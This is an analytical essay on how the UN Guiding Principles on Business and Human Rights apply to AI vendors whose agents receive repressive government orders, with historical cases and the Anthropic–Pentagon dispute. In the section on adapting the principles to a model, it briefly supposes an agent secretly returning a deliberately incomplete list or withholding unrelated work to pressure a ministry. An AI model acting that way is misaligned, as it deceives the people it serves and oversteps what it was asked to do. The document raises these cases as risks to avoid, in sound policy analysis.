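Even if an agent does well in tests, a company still has to decide whether to sell it to the interior ministry, and has to deal with the ministry when the agent declines an order. The UN Guiding Principles include a rule for these decisions that covers conflicts between local law and human rights. Allison-Hope and Levine cite this rule against contracts that permit "all lawful use".

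### A responsibility without a treaty

In 2003 a UN expert body proposed norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the following year the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. In 2005 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie as his special representative on business and human rights. Ruggie attached the Guiding Principles to his final report in March 2011, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them that June.

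The UN Guiding Principles give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. The states' duty comes from treaties they have ratified. Companies cannot ratify treaties, and their responsibility comes from a general expectation that businesses should not harm people in the course of their work. According to the commentary on Principle 12, this responsibility is separate from legal liability, which national law largely defines. A company that ignores the responsibility may lose investors or public contracts even if it has broken no law.

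Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale, in *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards* (2018), suggest that the responsibility might be slightly stronger than this because Principle 23 uses the verb "honour", which is rare in human rights law. The International Court of Justice has used it where one body incurs an obligation and another has to meet it. Companies might therefore have a moral responsibility, with some legal effects, that derives from the duties of states. One verb is weak support for this conclusion, and they offer it only as a possibility.

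### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in. Principle 12 identifies these rights, which include all those in the ICCPR. Principle 13 distinguishes the ways a company can be involved in harm, and Principles 19 and 22 set out what each one requires. The examples in the table are illustrative.

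| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | An AI company publishes protesters' names itself | Stop, and help put the harm right |
| It contributes to the harm | Its agent matches the faces for the ministry | Stop its own part, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help put the harm right |
| Its product is directly linked to the harm | The ministry stores the list in the company's ordinary database software | Use its influence and consider leaving, but it need not provide a remedy itself |

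The commentary counts state bodies among a company's business relationships, so the vendor cannot disregard what the ministry does just because it is part of a government. The vendor could still argue that it sold a general tool and is only linked to the harm. This argument is more convincing if the ministry runs the model on its own computers than if every comparison runs on the vendor's servers. It is also weaker if the vendor has trained the agent to refuse some orders, because the vendor has then helped decide which orders the agent carries out.

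### Due diligence and leverage

Principles 17 to 21 describe human rights due diligence. A company assesses how it might harm people, acts on what it finds, checks whether its action worked and reports on the results. The assessment covers risks to people as well as to the company. The company should start the assessment early, because a contract can create risks, and repeat it when circumstances change, for instance if social tensions rise. It should consult the people it might harm or, where that is impossible, independent experts such as human rights defenders.

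A company's response depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it can try to gain some, for example by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would harm people.

According to the commentary, leaving is harder when a relationship is "crucial" to the company, for example because it provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. This describes a supplier, so a ministry that is merely a very profitable customer does not obviously qualify. As long as the abuse continues and the company stays in the relationship, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and be prepared to accept the consequences, including legal ones.

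Smit and colleagues interviewed in-house lawyers and other staff at transnational companies. Companies that needed an operating licence said they often had little ability to influence governments, and those selling to large governments in competitive markets could have little leverage. A ministry that can choose between several AI models may likewise ignore a complaint from one vendor.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to repair if it waited. A harm is severe if it is grave, if it affects many people, or if no one can restore the people affected to their earlier position. The face-matching list would probably qualify as severe because officials could remember the names even if a court ordered the ministry to delete them.

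Under the United Nations' 2012 interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, low probability alone does not justify giving a severe risk less priority. This would not work as a rule for when an AI agent should refuse, but a company can follow it because it only determines which problems the company deals with first.

### Does Principle 23 ever require disobedience?

Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When requirements conflict, they should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". They should also treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance.

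Neither the principle nor its commentary instructs a company to break domestic law. Under the commentary, where the domestic context makes it "impossible" to meet the responsibility fully, the company should still uphold people's rights "to the greatest extent possible" and show what it has done. The commentary does not explain what counts as impossible. For example, if a statute fines companies for refusing an order, a company could still refuse and pay the fine.

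The Guiding Principles do not say that domestic law always prevails, either. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, updated in 2011, do put domestic law first. As quoted by Smit and colleagues, they say a company should honour human rights principles "to the fullest extent which does not place them in violation of domestic law". The Guiding Principles have no such limit, but Smit and colleagues still read Principle 23 as expecting companies to keep complying with national law while they look for ways to respect human rights. They find no hierarchy in international law that would resolve a direct conflict.

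The United Nations guide distinguishes laws that require an abuse from laws that only allow it, and many apparent conflicts involve the second kind. When a law only allows the abuse, the company should follow the higher international standard, and it can do so without breaking the law. The vendor can decline the face-matching order if the protest statute lets the ministry identify people but does not require suppliers to help.

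If the statute does oblige them, the guide offers "no blueprint". The company should first find out exactly what the law requires, since the law may be more ambiguous than it looks. It can ask the authorities for clarification or challenge the requirement. Some of the companies that Smit and colleagues interviewed delayed compliance until the authorities pressed them, and one interviewee spoke of "responsible non-compliance". Foreign companies in apartheid South Africa did something similar by adopting the Sullivan Principles, which called for desegregated workplaces in defiance of local law. But the interviewees thought open non-compliance was appropriate only in extremely limited circumstances, and Smit and colleagues note that it may breach the first part of Principle 23.

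The third part of Principle 23 comes closest to setting a limit on obedience. Under the guide, a company should treat possible involvement in gross abuses like possible involvement in a serious crime, whatever the local law says. According to the commentary to Principle 17, most international case law treats knowingly giving practical assistance as complicity if the assistance has a substantial effect on the crime. A vendor that knew its lists were leading to torture could not resolve the problem by citing a valid statute. Even then, the guide's advice is to consider carefully "whether and how it can continue to operate with integrity", which suggests leaving the country more than staying and disobeying.

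The face-matching order alone would probably not count as a gross abuse. The Guiding Principles therefore support refusal if the statute merely permits the order, but do not settle whether suppliers should refuse if the statute compels them to carry it out. The proposed ceiling covers both cases.

### What the vendor should do

Before the sale, the vendor should find out which kind of statute it faces and ask local lawyers and civil liberties groups how the police have treated protesters. It could then write a contract that bars identifying people at assemblies unless a court approves, or supply the agent without a connection to the identity register. The Danish drug company Lundbeck took a comparable step after learning that American authorities were using one of its epilepsy drugs for executions. According to Smit and colleagues, it routed distribution through a single sales point and prohibited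 that use in its contracts.

The vendor should also decide who will handle a disputed order. Companies often refer such decisions to headquarters, which puts some distance between the person deciding and the officials pressuring local staff.

When the order arrives, the agent should decline to start and pass it to that person, who asks the ministry for the order's purpose and legal basis. If the statute requires suppliers to assist with "lawful identification requests", the vendor could interpret this as covering only named suspects and offer to search the footage for them. If the ministry insists on identifying everyone in the crowd, the vendor can ask a court to rule.

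If the court upholds the order, the vendor can comply as narrowly as possible while objecting in public, refuse and accept the penalty, or withdraw. It also has to consider that the police could arrest its local employees for the agent's refusal. One interviewee said "a company is not an embassy" when discussing companies that try to apply their own standards on their own premises.

After refusing, the vendor should check whether the ministry is using the vendor's other products to obtain the same names. It should report publicly on how it handled the order, without revealing anything that could expose the protesters or its staff. If the agent had already returned some names, the vendor has contributed to the harm and should help repair it, perhaps by supporting an application to have the list deleted. Under Principle 29, the vendor should also provide a channel through which people can complain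 to it, but protesters who don't know about the list cannot complain about it.

### From a company to a model

The UN human rights office's B-Tech Project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) presents the results of six months of research and consultation. The guidance covers companies that supply AI knowledge and resources, those involved at any stage of an AI system's life, and those that use or operate it. A model's developer, a firm that adapts it for police work and a contractor that runs it for a ministry would therefore each have a responsibility that they could not leave entirely to the others.

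B-Tech also produced a *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, which starts from harm to people and links it to particular rights. A developer could use it to decide which orders to include in a model's training and tests. In the interview *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, a UN official adds that the effects depend on the tool, the sector and how strong the rule of law is in the country, so a developer cannot decide a case from a taxonomy alone.

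B-Tech addresses its recommendations to lawmakers, standard setters, businesses and civil society. A developer that wanted a model to apply the Guiding Principles during a task would have to adapt them for the model.

| For a company | For a model handling one order |
|---|---|
| Assess the effects on people before the sale and during use | Apply the company's assessment, and look for signs that it no longer fits |
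| Consult the people affected | Refer the order to someone who can consult them |
| Use leverage over the customer | Ask questions and decline, but do not bargain |
| Consider ending the relationship | Decline this order only |
| Track the results and report publicly | Record the order, the answers and the reason for refusing |
| Help repair the harm | Report any part of the work already done |

Of the things the Guiding Principles ask of companies, using leverage is the hardest to apply to an AI model. A company may tell a ministry that it will not renew a contract unless practices change. A model that withheld payroll work until the ministry dropped a face-matching order would be going beyond refusing to take part and pressuring the ministry.

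The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" is also risky as an instruction to a model. A model might follow it by returning a deliberately incomplete list to protect the protesters. The developer would have to specify that honouring human rights means asking questions, offering a narrower search or openly declining.

The distinction between laws that allow an abuse and laws that require it creates a more serious difficulty. If a developer's model specification told the model to obey whenever the law required an abuse, a government could end the refusals by changing "may" to "shall" in its statute. To prevent this, the developer would need to add a rule that the model refuses in both cases and leaves the company to deal with the legal consequences. A first refusal fits easily with the Guiding Principles because it gives the company time to seek clarification, but a final refusal despite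 a clear legal requirement is the developer's own policy, and the developer should say so.

Smit and colleagues also report the legal scholar Yael Ronen's objection that a company is badly placed to judge whether a government request for customer data is proportionate, because it does not know what the state knows or intends. The objection applies even more to a model in the middle of a task, which knows less than the company. This is a reason for the company to do most of the human rights assessment in advance and give the model specific instructions.

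### What has become law

Parts of the Guiding Principles are now binding in some places. Many countries can prosecute companies for complicity in crimes, and a 2017 French law requires the country's largest companies to carry out due diligence. The European Union adopted a wider directive in 2024, then cut it back before it applied to anyone.

The revised directive has been in force since 18 March 2026. According to the European Commission, it covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with at least €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. Member states must pass national laws by 26 July 2028 and apply most of them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and people harmed by a breach are entitled to full compensation if the company is liable under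 national law. Some of the largest AI developers may meet the turnover test, but a small facial recognition firm would not.

The duties are also lighter than those in the Guiding Principles. Under the European Union's amending directive, companies first identify the general areas where harm is most likely, using only information reasonably available to them. They then look closely at the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. A company that follows this process faces no penalty under the directive for a harm it fails to find.

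The directive probably does not cover a government's use of a product it has bought. It applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which Article 3 of the 2024 text defines mainly in terms of suppliers. On the customers' side, the chain includes only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, and an interior ministry using an AI agent does none of these things.

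Protesters might have a better argument if the vendor hosted the agent, because the matching would then happen on the vendor's servers and could count as part of its own operations. The directive's annex includes arbitrary interference with privacy, citing Article 17 of the ICCPR. No court can test the argument until the national rules apply in 2029. A member state that wanted a clearer answer could pass its own law, since the revision still lets national parliaments impose due diligence duties for specific products, services or situations, which could include facial recognition sold to the police.

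## Technology firms that supplied repressive states, and the Global Network Initiative

Companies were selling technology to repressive governments long before the Guiding Principles existed. In five well-known cases, dating from 1970 to 2025, companies reacted very differently when people found out what a government had done with the company's help. In each case, the company or the government could argue that its conduct was legal.

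### Polaroid and the South African passbooks

Under apartheid, South African law required Black people over sixteen to carry a passbook with their photograph. The police used passbooks to control where Black people lived and worked, and arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year under the pass laws. Polaroid, an American camera company, made an identity-card system called the ID-2 that produced a finished card within minutes. Polaroid's South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch, sold Polaroid products to the government, and neither American nor South African law prohibited the sales.

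In October 1970 two Black employees at Polaroid in Massachusetts, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, found a mock-up of a South African identity card at work. They organized protests and called for a boycott of Polaroid until it left South Africa. In January 1971 Polaroid promised to stop all sales to the South African government, though it would keep selling to other customers there. A few weeks later it dismissed Hunter.

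In November 1977 the Boston Globe reported that Frank & Hirsch had secretly kept supplying the government, partly through a Johannesburg pharmacy. Polaroid, which had not discovered the sales itself, then ended its business in South Africa. The 1971 promise had not stopped the sales, but it gave the newspaper something specific to check.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist, used his Yahoo email account to send his notes on a government directive to a pro-democracy website in the United States. The directive told newspapers how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. State security officials demanded in writing that Yahoo's Beijing office provide information about the account, and Yahoo complied. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets, and he served almost nine.

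Yahoo's role became public when Reporters Without Borders published the court's judgment. Jerry Yang, a co-founder, responded that Yahoo had to obey local law wherever it did business. In 2006 its general counsel told Congress that the company had not known what the investigation was about. The following year the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, published the demand Yahoo had received. It named the suspected offence as "state secrets", a charge Chinese prosecutors often used against journalists, so someone at Yahoo had seen the suspected offence.

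At a congressional hearing in November 2007, members of Congress berated Yang in front of Shi's mother, and he apologized to her. A week later, Yahoo settled a lawsuit by Shi and another prisoner.

Yahoo also set up a human rights programme, which changed at least one decision. Before launching a service in Vietnamese, the company assessed the risks and chose to run it from Singapore, so that Vietnamese police could not present a demand at a local office. This probably protected users better than a promise to scrutinize each demand, because it took effect before any official made a request.

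### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, supplied technology for the Golden Shield, a Chinese system for policing the internet and tracking people. In a document leaked in 2008, the company quoted a Chinese official calling Falun Gong, a spiritual movement China had banned, an "evil cult". A Cisco presentation from that year advertised that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web, according to the Associated Press report *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (KSAT, 2026).

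Falun Gong members sued Cisco in an American court in 2011. They alleged that it had designed technology for the Chinese government knowing that officials would use it to find, detain and torture believers. Cisco denied this. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, emphasized that the company had sold its products lawfully. After the Tiananmen killings, Congress had banned exports of police equipment to China, but the ban did not cover ordinary networking equipment.

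The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal courts over violations of international law. The Supreme Court's 2004 *Sosa* decision, which held that federal courts could not enforce the ICCPR, also allowed judges to recognize a few new kinds of claim under the statute. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, decided on 23 June 2026, six of the nine justices ruled that judges could no longer do so.

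Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, argued mainly that only Congress should create a right to sue and that suits over abuses abroad almost always affect foreign policy. She called the class of cases in which judges could safely allow a new claim "a null set". The ruling leaves at most three kinds of claim that lawyers recognized in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct, a government's promise to let someone travel unharmed.

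One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight justices held that this word does not cover people who only assist a torturer.

The justices left open whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, and whether an accomplice must intend a crime or only know about it. No court heard the evidence, because the two sides spent fifteen years arguing about whether the case could proceed. David Scheffer, who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, complained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling prevents any effective examination of such claims under federal law. The majority said Congress can pass a statute if it wants these suits. The Trump administration had sided with Cisco, according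 to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*, so a new statute seems unlikely soon.

The ruling also takes away much of the leverage plaintiffs had to win settlements. The plaintiffs in the Yahoo case had sued under the same two statutes, and the majority acknowledged in a footnote that companies had paid large sums to settle suits under the older one. Three weeks after the ruling, the military contractor CACI (2026) attached the opinion to a brief asking an appeals court to throw out a jury verdict over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

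Cisco was one of many American suppliers. In 2025 an Associated Press investigation found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, with encouragement from both Republican and Democratic administrations. It traced part of the predictive policing used in Xinjiang to Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once sold IBM's police software and then copied it. IBM replied that it had ended the relationship in 2014. Several suppliers responded that they had complied with export law, and no one has shown otherwise, but compliance did not depend on how the police would use the equipment.

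### Amesys in Libya

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting and analysing communications. Journalists found one of the monitoring centres after rebels took Tripoli in 2011. Amesys said it had followed French, European and international rules, and that Western governments were rebuilding relations with Libya when it signed the contract.

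Two human rights organizations filed a criminal complaint in Paris that October, accusing Amesys and its managers of complicity in torture. French prosecutors saw too little evidence to investigate, but a judge opened a case in 2012. Libyan victims joined it and testified. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016. They reportedly showed officials using the system to track, arrest and torture opponents.

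Judges charged the company, two executives and two employees in 2021. The following year an appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but cancelled those against the employees. By April 2025 the judges had appointed a technical expert, but there had been no trial.

The French case has still gone further than the American one, because French law lets victims join a criminal case and ask a judge to investigate when prosecutors will not. But the prospect of a trial did little to stop the trade. Amesys's parent company sold the surveillance business in 2012, and its new owners, who later called it Nexa Technologies, sold a similar system to Egypt.

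### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, which gathers signals intelligence for the Israeli military, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit turned to Microsoft because its own equipment could not hold "an entire population's phone calls". By July the military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. The military responded that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law.

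Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) hired an outside law firm to investigate and said its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, the company's president, Smith, explained that Microsoft applied the same ban in every country. It therefore did not have to decide whether the surveillance was legal in Israel.

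Smith also thanked the Guardian, because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without reading its customer's data. Microsoft refused to read the data and searched only its own business records. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that when Microsoft ended the investigation in June 2026, nobody working for it had examined what the military had stored. Microsoft's commitment to customer privacy protected the unit that recorded the calls but not the people who made them, because they were not its customers.

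An AI agent would have had more information than Microsoft did, because it has to process the data to do its work. If the unit had asked an agent to transcribe and search the calls, the agent could have declined without any Microsoft employee listening to them.

The withdrawal probably did little to limit the surveillance. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. Microsoft kept other contracts with the defence ministry.

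The head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and the company promised to review contracts with security agencies more strictly before signing them. It also opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The year before, it had dismissed several employees who protested at its offices.

Berger, a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, thinks companies may have to act as a check on governments because courts tend to defer to them on security. But he asks where this would stop, since an intelligence unit also uses Word and Excel. He also warns that security agencies may avoid foreign suppliers that can cut them off without notice. He wants companies to publish clear policies in advance.

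### The Global Network Initiative

The Shi Tao case helped create the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body that sets rules for how technology companies respond to governments. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in October 2008 with human rights organizations, academics and investors, as Converge Digest's *Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft Vow to Defend Human Rights Online* (2008) reported. Facebook joined in 2013, and seven telecommunications companies, including Nokia, Orange and Vodafone, joined in 2017. By 2024, the GNI had more than 100 members of all kinds.

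Its principles cover only privacy and freedom of expression. They take their content from the Universal Declaration, the ICCPR and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and a later revision refers to the UN Guiding Principles. Company members agree to handle a government's demand for data or censorship in four main ways:

- **Written legal basis.** They ask for the demand in writing, with the law it relies on and the name of the responsible official.
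- **Narrow reading.** They interpret the demand, and the government's authority to make it, as narrowly as they can.
- **Challenge.** They ask the government to withdraw or change a demand that is too broad or inconsistent with human rights standards, and consider going to court.
- **Disclosure.** They tell users which laws could force the company to hand over or remove material, and notify the people affected where the law allows it.

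These rules would have helped Shi Tao only a little. Yahoo received a written demand that named an offence under Chinese law. It might have withheld some of the data by reading the demand narrowly, but a Chinese court was very unlikely to overrule the state security service. Under the GNI's principles, as under Principle 23, companies should comply with local law while they look for ways to respect human rights, so the GNI does not tell a company to disobey. Reporters Without Borders took part in the drafting but declined to sign, arguing that a case like Shi Tao's could happen again.

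Companies also commit to assessing the risks to human rights before they enter a country or launch a product there, and this commitment gives greater protection. Yahoo, for example, decided to run its Vietnamese service from Singapore.

### Assessments that every company passes

Every two to three years, independent assessors review each member company's procedures and a selection of real cases. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), the GNI's board then decides whether the company is sincerely trying to apply the principles and is improving.

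In each of the four cycles up to 2021/2022, the board found that every company it assessed met this standard. This may mean only conscientious companies join. It also reflects a standard that measures effort rather than results, so a company can pass even if its disclosures have sent someone to prison.

Companies also have some control over the process. They sit on the board that makes the decision, and a company can correct errors and suggest redactions in its report before the board sees it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*. The public versions combine cases from different companies and leave out some names. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* says this protects companies' ability to resist governments. The concern is real, because an official who reads how a company avoided his demand can write the next one differently. But outsiders can't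 tell from these versions whether a particular company resisted anything. The board sends companies recommendations, and the fifth assessment cycle, which began in 2024, lets more members take part in the reviews.

The most damaging criticism of the GNI came in October 2013, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and founding member, resigned. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed how much data American companies were giving to the National Security Agency under secret orders. Without accusing the companies of bad faith, the EFF argued that the law prevented them from telling other members the truth, so it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what they said.

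The GNI largely accepted the point. In its next public report, it acknowledged that assessors could not examine secret national security orders in the United States and called on the government to allow more disclosure. Its supporters could also cite Yahoo, which had faced a threatened fine of $250,000 a day when it challenged one of these orders in a secret court in 2008 and lost. The public could not read most of the record until 2014.

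Yahoo later gave the critics better evidence. In 2016 the GNI's board found Yahoo and the other four internet companies compliant. A few months later Reuters reported that in 2015 Yahoo had secretly searched all its users' incoming email at the request of American intelligence, apparently without challenging the request in court. Yahoo called the report misleading and said it interpreted every government request narrowly. The GNI's assessment could not settle the matter, because the assessors had no access to secret orders.

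The gap also matters for AI. If a government can order a supplier to help and forbid it to tell anyone, a public commitment to refuse loses much of its value, because outsiders can't check whether the supplier has kept it.

### AI developers and AI sold to governments

Google, Microsoft and Meta all develop AI models and are long-standing members of the GNI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have joined.

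The Global Network Initiative (GNI) argues in *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* that existing human rights standards apply to AI and that no new framework is needed. Its assessments of members cover their use of AI, and it helped the UN's B-Tech Project write its guidance on generative AI. In October 2025 it published a policy brief on what governments' purchases of AI mean for human rights.

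The GNI's rules fit an AI service sold to a state only loosely. They mainly protect a company's users when a government asks for their data. In the face-matching order, the ministry is the user, and the protesters have no relationship with the company. The ministry already has the footage and the register, so it doesn't need data from the company. A member that sold the agent should have assessed the risk before the sale, but no GNI rule specifically requires it to refuse such a contract or to train the agent to decline.

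The first three rules would add little to what a vendor should already do under the Guiding Principles when it receives such an order. Disclosure is harder, because telling the protesters would go beyond refusing to take part. The company could instead publish how many such orders its agents receive and decline each year.

### Why some companies changed course

Journalists or campaigners exposed all five companies, so exposure alone does not explain why some of them changed. Cisco denied the allegations and won in court. The surveillance business that Amesys built gained new owners and a new customer.

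Litigation achieved little. The Cisco and Amesys cases both began in 2011, and neither has produced a trial. Yahoo settled within months of being sued, but this was a week after Congress humiliated its founder at a televised hearing, which may have mattered more than the lawsuit.

Polaroid and Microsoft are the two companies that cut off a government customer. Employees at both had protested publicly, at the risk of their jobs. Both had also made a specific promise, Polaroid not to sell to the South African state and Microsoft not to support mass surveillance of civilians. Once reporters had evidence that the customer was getting what the company had promised not to supply, managers could no longer defend the sale by saying it was legal. Broader commitments seem to have had less effect. Microsoft had belonged to the GNI for almost seventeen years when the Guardian published its report, and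 Microsoft's own review had found nothing wrong.

Five famous cases cannot prove that this combination is what works, partly because they leave out any sales that stayed secret. Leaving also cost both companies fairly little, since Polaroid's South African market was small and Microsoft kept most of its Israeli business.

Government pressure can also work. In February 2024 the United States restricted exports to Sandvine, a Canadian network company, because Egypt had used its products to monitor and censor the internet. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries, and the United States lifted the restrictions that October. Its successor, AppLogic Networks, reports that Sandvine had left more than 20 of them by the end of 2025. The company became a full member of the GNI in November 2026, so, like Yahoo, it made its commitment to human rights after a scandal.

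An AI vendor can list the uses it forbids before it sells anything, rather than waiting for a scandal, and tell its staff how to report a breach. A ministry could argue for months about whether a face-matching order is compatible with a general promise to respect human rights, but it would have much less room to argue if the contract specifically prohibited that use.

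## Enforceability: who can make a refusal hold against a state

Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses of its AI model Claude by the US military. When the company refused to drop the prohibitions in 2026, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Critics who call human rights law unenforceable would expect this, because they argue that no court will enforce the law on behalf of an AI that refuses to obey, and that a state can punish the developer or replace the system.

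### What international courts can do

The ICCPR has no court. If a state accepts the complaints procedure, its victims can take a case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which sends the state its "views". The Committee expects states to respond in good faith, but the views are not binding judgments and nobody can enforce them. Belarus executed several prisoners while the Committee was still considering their complaints, and later left the procedure. Only individuals can complain, so a protester could bring a case about the face-matching order once the national courts had rejected her claim, but an AI agent or its developer could not.

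The International Criminal Court issues binding judgments, but it tries only natural persons, and only for the gravest crimes. The crime must normally have happened in a member state or the suspect must be a citizen of one, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation to the court. In 2020 its prosecutor declined to investigate the alleged crimes in Xinjiang, mainly because they had happened in China, which is not a member. The court also relies on its members to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, despite the court's warrant.

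The International Criminal Court is more vulnerable to a powerful state than that state is to the court. In February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and later on several judges. American companies generally may not serve people under such sanctions. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. By October 2025, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package. The sanctions of October 2026 cover the whole court, so every office that still depends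 on American software may now face a similar loss of service.

The European Court of Human Rights can offer a little more, because its judgments bind member states and companies can bring cases there. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, and a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), brought by a Telegram user, the European Court held that Russia had violated his right to private life, because obeying such an order would weaken encryption for everyone. A developer might use similar reasoning against a European government that ordered it to remove a refusal from its model. But the *Podchasov* ruling came more than six years after the order, and by then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights.

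### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the Pentagon dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human in ultimate control.

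In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs in mind. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

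Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed that deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, under two statutes, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

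The government did not behave as if Claude were easy to replace. On the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that month, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".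 But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor.

The case under the second statute went to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The United States was then at war, and the judges described what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

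On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The second statute covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to decline tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. They held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they also concluded the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply-chain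 risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

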